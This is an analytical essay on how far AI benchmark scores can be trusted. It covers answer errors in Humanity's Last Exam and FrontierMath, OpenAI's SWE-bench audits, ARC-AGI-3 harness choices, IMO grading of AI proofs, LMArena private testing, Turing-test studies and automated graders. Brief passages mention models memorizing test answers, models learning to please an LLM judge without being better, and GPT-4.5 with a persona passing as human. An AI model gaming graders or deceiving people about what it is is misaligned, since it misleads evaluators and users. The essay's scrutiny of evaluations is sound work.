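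FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited part of Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the company used its agent Crow and independent experts to check all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Peer-reviewed research contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later did its own check and reported an error rate of 18%. The 321 questions make up 13% of the exam, and their error rate is a poor guide to the error rate of the mathematics questions, whose answers have to be checked differently.

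Some of the errors probably came from how the designers built the exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. Ríos points to the rule for selecting questions, which kept only those that frontier models failed. Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and that a model correctly answers 80% of the other 950. The rule discards the 760 questions the model gets right, leaving 190 sound questions and, unless the model repeats the experts' mistakes, all 50 wrong ones. The selection rule alone has then raised the error rate from 5% to 21%.

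| Benchmark | Items reviewed in depth | How the auditors chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | o3 often failed them | 59.4% of the 138 faulty |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 | An automated filter flagged them | 27.4% or 34.1% of the 731 broken |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | Whole collection | Errors in 42% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 321 of 2,500 | Text-only chemistry and biology | About 30% of the 321 contradicted by research |

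### An auditor whose own models compete

OpenAI carried out both SWE-bench audits, and its models compete on both tests. Even a careful audit can favour the auditor if it starts from the auditor's own failures. Suppose two models each pass 400 of 500 problems. Each fails 40 faulty problems, but they have only 20 of these in common. The first model's developer audits that model's failures and removes the 40 faulty problems. The first model still passes 400, now out of 460, or 87%. The second had passed 20 of the removed problems, so it drops to 380 out of 460, or 83%.

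OpenAI didn't rescore any models this way, since it gave up SWE-bench Verified altogether. But it did choose when to check the benchmark for faults. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and a company has more reason to look for faults in a test when its scores have stalled than when they are climbing.

A company also controls its own announcements. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI had changed several scores after publishing its launch post for GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, in The Next Web, gives examples from her reporting. The FrontierMath score for Claude Fable 5.1, a rival model from Anthropic, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by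 a few percentage points depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI, who doesn't see such changes as gaming, suggested requiring companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a figure.

There is still a good case for trusting the audits. OpenAI's findings were embarrassing to the company, which had created SWE-bench Verified and had to retract its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. It published evidence that its own model had memorized answers. It also publishes unflattering comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes a results table in which Astra scores 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, behind Fable 5.1 at 65.0%. A developer that has run its model 64 times on every problem also knows where to look for faults, and few outsiders can afford that many runs.

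Outsiders can also check individual faults, for example by opening the "get_annotation" problem and seeing that its description doesn't mention that name. The overall rate is much harder to check because it depends on hundreds of judgements about how serious a fault is, and nobody outside OpenAI can check why it audited one benchmark and not another. It seems reasonable to believe OpenAI about the faults it documents, treat its 30% as a rough estimate, and prefer somebody else's advice on which benchmark to use next.

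Models now do some of this auditing. OpenAI used agents built on its coding tool Codex, FutureHouse used Crow, and Epoch's review was AI-assisted. An auditing model may make the same mistake as the models being tested. It would then report a correct answer as wrong, and if the designers changed the key to match, every model that makes that mistake would gain a point. Human review is meant to prevent this. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers called more tasks broken than the agents did, and they chose the same kind of fault as the agents in 74% of cases. This suggests that the agents didn't report too many faults. But the engineers judged only tasks that an automated filter had selected, so the comparison can't replace validating the audit itself.

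### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

FrontierMath's errors are a failure of competence, but an earlier dispute concerned its independence from OpenAI. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished problems, so that no model could have seen them in training. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had funded the benchmark and Epoch kept this quiet until the day o3 was unveiled. The dispute began when an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians writing the problems hadn't known about the funding. One participant in the forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* called the arrangement an obvious conflict of interest.

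Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 still in preparation, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to give the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly.

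The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admitted that it should have done so more systematically. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly.

OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train models on the problems, and an OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, wrote that the company hadn't used them to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. There is no evidence that he was wrong. But a developer with access to the problems can benefit without training on them, for instance by picking whichever version of a model does best on them, and a score is weaker evidence when readers have to take the developer's word that it didn't use the answers. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its result accurately but, according to The Decoder,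 also said that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the reserved problems.

Reserving problems is the right remedy, but a set of 50 is small. If a model's true success rate is 25% on both the reserved problems and the other 250, chance alone will often separate its two scores by ten points. An evaluator would need a gap of about 13 points to be 95% confident that it wasn't due to chance alone. The reserved set could therefore expose a model that had memorized the answers but would probably miss a modest advantage.

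Epoch AI now discloses next to the benchmark that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's money caused the wrong answers. The corrected version came nearly a year and a half after the funding dispute, and an independent designer could have made the same mathematical mistakes.

### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Before Astra's result, a forum commenter, momom2, called the baseline very noisy and objected that the scoring penalizes sub-human performance quadratically. Under such a rule, an agent that takes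 twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit.

ARC Prize also writes that humans can solve 100% of the environments. That figure means some people have solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

That estimate comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which criticizes the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and had the model summarize a long record rather than cutting it, as it already does in its products. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%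 to 38.3%.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize justified its plain harness by arguing that the benchmark should measure the model's own intelligence, not that of the people who build software for a particular task. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a strong argument against harnesses designed around the games, but a weaker one against a general memory setting that any developer can switch on.

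Five weeks after OpenAI's complaint, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra under both conditions. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's memory features. The table gives scores and costs for the semi-private games, taken from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize doesn't publish these games but has to send them to the developer's servers during a test.

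| Reasoning effort | Maximum | High | Medium | Low | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness, score | 62.7% | 54.8% | 38.6% | 17.5% | 35.2% |
| Standard harness, cost | $26,098 | $40,705 | $48,090 | $38,166 | $49,791 |
| Provider Adapter harness, score | 98.6% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.0% | 96.7% |
| Provider Adapter harness, cost | $17,332 | $18,817 | $19,285 | $21,298 | $23,457 |

The amount of reasoning the model does affects its score heavily with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. (The odd order of the last two Standard scores may be partly chance, since ARC Prize uses a single run for each.) OpenAI claims on its launch page that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which normally means that scores are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate good models from better ones. That is true with the Provider Adapter, but Astra is still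 37 points below the maximum with the Standard harness.

The launch page also lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote says that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, while the other two scores come from the Standard one. The Next Web, which had repeated the comparison with Sol in its launch coverage, later pointed out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Astra's improvement over Sol is large either way, but it is less clear how much of its lead over Opus 5 comes from the model rather than the harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims to have reached 99.95% with Opus 5 and its own harness, but ARC Prize hasn't verified this result.

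Which score to use depends on the comparison. For ranking models from different companies, the Standard harness has the advantage of giving every model the same interface. For comparing a model with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, because the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. A firm that plans to buy Astra will use it with the memory features on, so it should also care more about the higher Provider Adapter score. ARC Prize now reports and labels both scores, which is better than declaring either one the true score.

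ARC Prize's authority to run these tests comes from its testing policy as well as from having invented them. Under the policy, staff and board members with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it, and three outside academics review the methods, though not each result. Some donors are AI companies, but the policy gives them no say over testing or publication. The policy also limits the cost of any single run on the semi-private games to $10,000, yet every Astra run in the table cost more than $17,000. If ARC Prize waived the limit for Astra, it should tell readers, who may compare the result with those of cheaper runs.

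### Whether the designer decides what a score means

The Next Web writes that OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and agreed that Astra had surpassed the human baseline, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But it said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for that was lacking.

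Someone might suspect ARC Prize of moving the goalposts. The benchmark has "AGI" in its name, and the paper describes the series as measuring the gap between current AI and human-level AGI, so readers might understandably think a perfect score means the gap has closed. ARC Prize also has an interest here, because an organization that builds successive tests of progress towards AGI has more to do while AGI is still some way off.

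The wording of *ARC-AGI-3* mostly rebuts the charge. The paper defines beating the benchmark as matching people's efficiency, averaged over all the private games, which the system has never seen. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. These standards were already different in the spring, when no frontier model scored even 1%. ARC Prize also gives a reason for the difference that doesn't depend on its own authority, which is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of life doesn't.

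A designer has special authority over some questions about its benchmark. ARC Prize can decide which runs count as verified, because "verified" is its own label. It also knows better than anyone what it left out of the games. But its views on what a score shows about intelligence are hypotheses, and one of them has already proved wrong. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even when they solved a game, but Astra needed about half as many as people did.

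Designers also lose control of their words once other people quote them. OpenAI's launch page quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* described this as third-party verification of a genuine jump, which is fair for the games. But someone who read only the launch page would learn that ARC Prize was impressed, not that it had declined to call the result AGI.

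To show that Astra is AGI in ARC Prize's sense, OpenAI would need evidence from skills that have nothing to do with coloured grids. If it had enough such evidence, it could reasonably make the claim whether or not ARC Prize agreed, but ARC Prize's agreement alone wouldn't have been enough.

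## Which human judges are qualified to grade

Proofs, essays and code changes can be right in many ways, so somebody usually has to read them and decide whether they are good enough. A judge whose verdicts will support a certificate has to know the subject, apply the criterion that the claim is about, and see enough of the work to apply it. She also has to grade consistently across answers and have no stake in the result.

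A qualified judge must apply the right criterion and be able to tell when an answer meets it. Suppose the designers of the bookkeeping test ask a retired accountant to mark its twenty written answers for the quality of their prose. She is competent and may be consistent, but her marks don't show whether the model can explain why two ledgers disagree. If the designers ask a gardener to mark the same answers for correctness, he has the right criterion but can't tell when an answer meets it. Neither set of marks is any use for the certificate. The designers can keep the accountant if they give her better instructions, but they have to replace the gardener.

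Agreement among judges wouldn't reveal either problem. Two accountants who both grade on style may agree closely, and so may two gardeners who are both impressed by long answers. High agreement is evidence that the judges are consistent, but it doesn't show which qualities they are grading.

How much a judge needs to see depends on the claim she is checking. She can catch an addition error from the finished accounts alone. To find out whether the model invented a missing receipt, she also needs the receipts, and to find out whether an employee helped the model, she must have watched it work.

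### Maintainers and the tests they overrule

In a real software project, maintainers, who may be volunteers or employees, read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the official code. This is a different standard from passing the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified, even when those tests are sound. Maintainers are therefore the obvious judges of whether a model produces code that a project would accept.

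In March 2026 METR published a study in which four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. Five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had written the changes while attempting 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR's counts imply that 265 of the changes had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed.

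METR tried to keep the reviews close to ordinary practice. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, where such projects are usually run, and weren't told whether a person or a model had written them. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, but they knew the changes had passed tests. METR told them to ignore missing tests in the models' work, which made the review more lenient than usual.

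The five models made 475 attempts at the 95 tasks, and the automated grader accepted about 56% of them. The maintainers' merge rate was 34.9 percentage points lower on average, or about 21%. METR assumed the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. This seems fair, because when they reviewed the 31 failures across 27 tasks, they found only one task on which the tests had rejected valid work.

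But the maintainers might simply have been too strict or too erratic. METR checked by slipping in 47 changes that people had written and that the projects had in fact merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. A judge who turns down about a third of the work that her own project once accepted is not very consistent, and a model shouldn't bear the whole cost of that. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68:

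21% / 0.68 ≈ 31%

On this scale, 100% means doing as well as the human changes. The tests had accepted all the human changes, so the automated score stays at 56%, and the gap shrinks to about 25 points (METR's own figure is 24.2, with a standard error of 2.7). Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would still not be merged.

The division assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accepted bad ones, the true share of mergeable work would be lower than 31%. The 68% is also only an estimate from 47 changes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the gap would be about 17 to 30 points, so there would still be a gap, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 24.2.

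On average, the maintainers rated the human changes 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that they disagreed with their predecessors mostly about finishing touches. When METR counted a change as a pass if it was at least about 80% of the way there, the models' scores were again roughly half their test scores.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes help show which grader was right. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own. In these cases the maintainers and the tests disagreed about whether the code worked, and the tests were too lax. Other changes fixed the problem but broke something elsewhere. Others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions. The tests can be right to pass a change that maintainers reject for poor style, because the tests don't measure style. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share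 of mergeable changes hardly rose, but many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

METR denies that its results show a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and tries again, so the study doesn't compare models with people on equal terms. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. METR says that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models, but it objects to taking a score of 60% to mean that the model can resolve 60% of real problems.

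Merge rates may have been improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but METR treats this as weak evidence. When it kept only the models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and on scikit-learn it reversed. The newest model in the study is now a year old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

### How the Olympiad marks a proof

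The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each. Contestants write full proofs, and markers called coordinators decide how many points an incomplete proof earns. vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, describes the work from a coordinator's side. The coordinators assigned to a problem first try to solve it themselves. Then, before seeing any student's paper, they write a confidential marking scheme that fixes the points for each kind of partial progress. For a 2024 problem about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters, drafting the scheme took most of a day, and nearly all the papers earned 0, 1 or 7 points.

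After the exam, the coordinators and the leader of each national team read that team's scripts separately, then meet to agree on the marks. The leader makes the best honest case for the students, and the coordinators try to hold every country to the same standard. People with a stake in the result therefore take part in the grading, but everyone understands their role, and they need the coordinators' agreement. In 2025 the marking scheme for the third problem was so strict that vEnhance several times had to ask the head of the marking team to come and confirm it to a leader.

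In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six IMO problems. Five full solutions are worth 35 points, which Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) calls "just enough for a gold medal". The two companies reached that score in different ways.

OpenAI graded its own entry in the International Math Olympiad. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. According to the newsletter The Sizzle, OpenAI had reportedly declined to join the organizers' process for AI companies and had three former Olympiad medallists mark the proofs. Former medallists can recognize a correct proof, but OpenAI picked them and they didn't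 have the official marking scheme.

This difficulty was foreseeable. In June 2025, Myers and Buzzard (2025) discussed online how to mark AI entries fairly. Joseph Myers thought a proper comparison with human scores needed the same marking schemes, which aren't public. Developers who wanted an independent assessment should therefore have asked the organizers in advance to have coordinators mark their scripts.

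Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, write that IMO coordinators "officially graded and certified" Google's results by the same criteria they used for students. They quote the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed that the model scored 35 points and called it a gold medal score.

### What "officially graded" meant

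Some graders of the students' papers objected to the word "official". A volunteer grader writes in *IMO 2025* (2025) that any claim to official grading is a misrepresentation "at best". The grader considers consulting one or two coordinators very different from submitting work through channels endorsed by the leaders of the problem-setting and marking teams. At dinner after the closing ceremony, employees of an AI company that the post doesn't name took laptops to graders and asked them to mark solutions on the spot.

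*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes the same scene and explains what such marking leaves out. A coordinator at a party has no team leader to argue with and no colleagues to keep the marks consistent. There were also no formal rules for AI entries. Companies did not have to publish bad results, whereas a student's zero on a problem is published.

Neither account shows that Google's scripts were among those marked at the dinner. Dolinar's statement is good evidence that the IMO endorsed the score of 35, but it doesn't establish how closely the marking followed the process used for students. The graders' complaint is about mandate more than competence, and nobody suggested that the coordinators couldn't follow a proof.

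The dispute probably matters little for judging the mathematics. Graders need a marking scheme mainly for incomplete solutions, since a complete and correct proof gets seven points under any scheme. Both companies published their proofs, so anyone with the training can check them. One participant in the forum discussion that followed the coordinator's post read both models' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected all of them to get full marks, despite some circling and wordiness.

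OpenAI's panel could be right about the substance of every proof and still be wrong about the medal, because a score of 34 would have missed gold. If a strict official marker had a 5% chance of taking a point off each of five proofs that looked complete, a model would keep all 35 points only 77% of the time.

The coordinators were well qualified to judge the proofs, but they saw only the finished work, so they couldn't judge whether a model had produced it under a contestant's conditions. Google noted in its announcement that the IMO's review didn't cover the company's system or processes. Dolinar told Scientific American, in *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, that the IMO couldn't validate the methods, including how much computing power the companies had used, whether a person had helped, or whether the results could be reproduced. Google disclosed that it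 had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on approaching IMO problems.

### Where the gold boundary comes from

The score needed for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is norm-referenced, meaning it depends on how the other contestants score. According to *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026), contestants are ranked by total score, and the jury approves the number of medals. It may give medals to more than half of the contestants only if two-thirds of its members agree. Gold, silver and bronze should be roughly in the ratio 1:2:3, so about one medal in six is gold, or one contestant in twelve if half receive medals.

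Ties make exact proportions impossible, so the jury has to choose between the nearest options. Since 2015 its members have voted using figures and bar charts showing the number of medals of each kind but not the corresponding scores. A member who doesn't know whether a boundary falls at 34 or 35 can't easily vote for the one that favors her own team.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contestants | 630 | 666 |
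| Total medals | 321 | 349 |
| Gold, silver, bronze | 72, 104, 145 | 55, 105, 189 |
| Gold boundary | 35 | 29 |

The target of one-sixth of the medals would have meant 53 or 54 golds in 2025. But vEnhance reports that 45 contestants tied on 35 points, so the jury could award 72 golds or, with a boundary one point higher, only 27. It chose 72, which was closer to the target. If it had set the higher boundary, the two AI systems would have missed gold with the same proofs. Google's announcement says that about 8% of contestants receive gold, which is the normal share, but in 2025 it was 11.4%.

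Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), a software company's blog post, gives the following year's boundary as 29. The rule for choosing the boundary was the same in both years, but it fell because high scores were rarer. Only 55 contestants reached 29 in 2026, whereas 72 had reached 35 the year before. This is most likely because the problems were harder as a set, since hundreds of students from much the same countries are unlikely to have become that much weaker in a year.

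The first AI gold medals were also weak evidence of progress. Epoch AI found that the five problems the systems solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved, so a model could have improved a great deal that year without its score changing.

### The perfect scores of 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their models had scored 42 out of 42. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. A perfect score earns a medal wherever the boundary is set, so the only question is who marked the papers.

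In an Agence France-Presse report on GMA News, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, Xiaohongshu says that companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to answer within a time limit, and that the organizers graded the solutions. The Romanian newspaper Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) also describes both companies' results as officially graded. These statements come from the companies, though, and neither report quotes an organizer confirming the 42s the way Dolinar confirmed Google's 35. Official grading is quite plausible, but the public evidence for it is weaker than it was for Google in 2025.

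Other perfect scores had different judges. Deedy Das, an investor, reported that four more models, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, scored 42 when he gave them the problems. Jurnalul reports that AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude did the marking. Cline also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a perfect score in its own test, with graders who had a rubric and a reference solution but didn't know which model had written each proof. Hiding the model's identity is a sensible protection against favouritism, but it doesn't qualify Cline's graders as IMO coordinators.

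### Votes in model arenas

A model arena replaces a few expert markers with a very large number of volunteers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the best-known one, Chatbot Arena, in 2023, and later renamed it LMArena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models wrote them. The operators turn the votes into ratings. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected chance that the first one wins a vote is

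P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 20-point lead wins about 53%. Models several places apart near the top of a leaderboard can therefore be hard for most visitors to distinguish.

These voters are excellent judges of some claims, such as the claim that visitors prefer one model's answers, because the preferences are their own. They bring their own requests, which makes the test hard to memorize, and they vote without seeing the models' names.

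They are much less suitable for supporting a claim that the answers are correct. A shopkeeper who asks how to account for the tax on a second-hand van, and gets two confident answers that disagree, can say which one she found clearer. She probably can't say which is right, because she had to ask. Her position is close to the gardener's, although the arena never told her to judge correctness.

In a 2024 paper, the platform's operators, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues, had graduate students check the facts and then judge a sample of the same contests as the voters. The students agreed with the voters 72% to 83% of the time, and with each other about 79% to 90% of the time. That is respectable, but the sample compared GPT-4 Turbo with clearly weaker models. Voters could still have trouble judging two strong models that differ only in a subtle mistake.

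Presentation affects the votes too. In August 2024 the operators added differences in length and formatting to the statistical model behind the ratings, to estimate how models would rank if their answers looked alike. Length mattered far more than headings, bold type or lists. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjustment doesn't cleanly separate style from substance, since an answer may be longer because it contains more of what the visitor needed.

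A developer can also tune a model to what voters like. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta described as optimized for conversation, reached second place on the leaderboard. The version Meta had released to the public joined a few days later and came in around 32nd. The votes for the experimental version may have been sincere, but anyone who chose the public model because of them was relying on evidence about a different model.

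### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the operators' reply

That same month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, about how LMArena treated different developers. It reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model in the arena and release only the one they preferred, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (ones whose files anyone can download) had received a combined 29.7%.

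Private testing can raise a score by luck. If a developer enters 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each measured rating by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points above that version's true rating. Access to arena data can also raise a score. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mix that included this data, its win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated test built from arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

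LMArena's operators replied that they had announced their policy on private testing a year earlier, and that it isn't unfair to a competitor when a developer submits more versions. They said they publish ratings only for the models companies release, and don't let companies quote their best results from private tests. They also disputed the study's figures on open models, and objected that the doubled win rate came from Arena-Hard, where a language model is the judge, and not from human votes.

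The reply is fairly convincing about luck, because an inflated rating should drift back towards its true value if a released model keeps collecting new votes. It is less convincing about tuning. A company that tries 27 genuinely different versions can find out which one visitors like best, and new votes won't remove that advantage because visitors really do prefer that version. Whether this is a fault depends again on the claim. It is ordinary product development if the claim is that people enjoy the model's answers, but if the claim is that the model is the most capable, it gives developers who can run many trials an advantage unrelated to capability.

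Several of the researchers who wrote the study worked at Cohere, a developer whose own models compete in the arena, and the operators depend on large developers for the models that attract visitors, so both sides had a stake. A neutral auditor with access to LMArena's logs could check the number of private versions and the shares of data.

### The Turing test

The Turing test requires a judge who is ignorant of the subject. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes.

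Turing offered this as a forecast, but later organizers turned it into a pass mark of 30% for the machine. In a BBC discussion broadcast in 1952, he described a jury "who should not be expert about machines" and said the machine would have to fool a considerable proportion of them, but he gave no number. He also guessed that at least a hundred years would pass before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

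Lay judges make sense if the claim is that ordinary people can't tell the machine from a person, because the judges can't be mistaken about whether it deceived them. But somebody has to choose who the judges are, how long they have and how many of them the machine must deceive, and the result depends on those choices.

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at an event the university had organized at the Royal Society in London. The program convinced 10 of 30 judges, or 33%, in five-minute conversations. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge. The organizers took their pass mark of more than 30% from Turing's forecast, so convincing nine judges would not have been enough. A program that deceives only 25% of such judges on average would have about a one-in-five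 chance of convincing at least 10 of 30.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much more careful version, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their judges were students at the University of California, San Diego, and paid participants recruited online. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which one was human. Jones and Bergen registered the design in advance. In some runs they told the model to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They also included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions.

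| System | Share of judges who chose it as the human | More than 30%? | At least 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Yes | No |
| ELIZA | 23% | No | No |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | No | No |

In this design, a judge who couldn't tell the human from the machine would pick the machine as the human half the time, so 50% is a more natural pass mark than 30%. With the same judges and conversations, GPT-4.5 without the persona passes at 30% but fails at 50%. With the persona, it passes at both marks, and judges picked it as the human considerably more often than the actual human.

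ELIZA has no understanding of what anyone types, yet 23% of the judges who met it picked it over a real person as the human, so its score helps show how well the judges could tell machines from people. Many of them made small talk about daily life, as people naturally do when getting to know someone, but this is a poor way to expose a language model. The experiment still shows that GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in a short chat with members of the public, which matters to anyone worried about fraud. Jones and Bergen suggest reading the test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, and leave open what it shows about intelligence.

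Other judges could make the test much harder. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass by 2029. Under their rules, three judges interview the machine and three human rivals for two hours each. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human and must be ranked at least as human as two of its rivals.

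## What an automated grader can establish

Expert judges are expensive and rarely stay available. *EuroExec* (2026) is a benchmark on which human experts grade models' answers to executive decision tasks. The paper notes that a second group of experts would give different scores, and that newer models become harder to add as the original experts move on. Many benchmark designers therefore leave the grading to software, and what a pass means depends on the kind of software.

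### Four kinds of automated grader

An exact-match grader compares the model's answer with a stored one, so a pass means the model produced the expected words or number. Some looser versions accept any answer that contains the expected words. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France with "Paris" as the stored answer. The looser grader accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, so running it again can't expose the fault.

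Unit tests run the model's code and check what it does, so a pass means the code behaved correctly in the cases tested. Citing work by Zhu and colleagues, Caban reports that extra tests changed 41% of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Some agent benchmarks check the final state of a database instead. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, presumably because the correct outcome was to leave the bookings unchanged.

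An LLM judge can score a single answer against a rubric. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes this as

ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the answer, C is the context that the judge receives and ŷ is its verdict. The context may include the question, the rubric and a reference answer. A pass means that one particular model, with one particular prompt, rated the answer as good enough. Changing the prompt or the judge may change the verdict.

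In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Both may be wrong, so a win shows only that the judge preferred one to the other. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the trade-off between comparing answers and scoring them one at a time. Single scores can miss small differences and are more likely to shift when someone replaces the judge. Comparisons partly avoid these problems, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred.

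Repeating a comparison can also change the winner. In an experiment in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the judge's chance of preferring a given item was between 20% and 80% for 43% of the pairs. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judge models and found that answer order had an effect of at most 0.04, while style had an effect of 0.10 to 0.76. Three of the judges preferred longer answers, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral, so the choice of judge partly determines which writing style wins. Models can also learn to produce answers that a judge rates higher but that are no better.

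### How to test a grader

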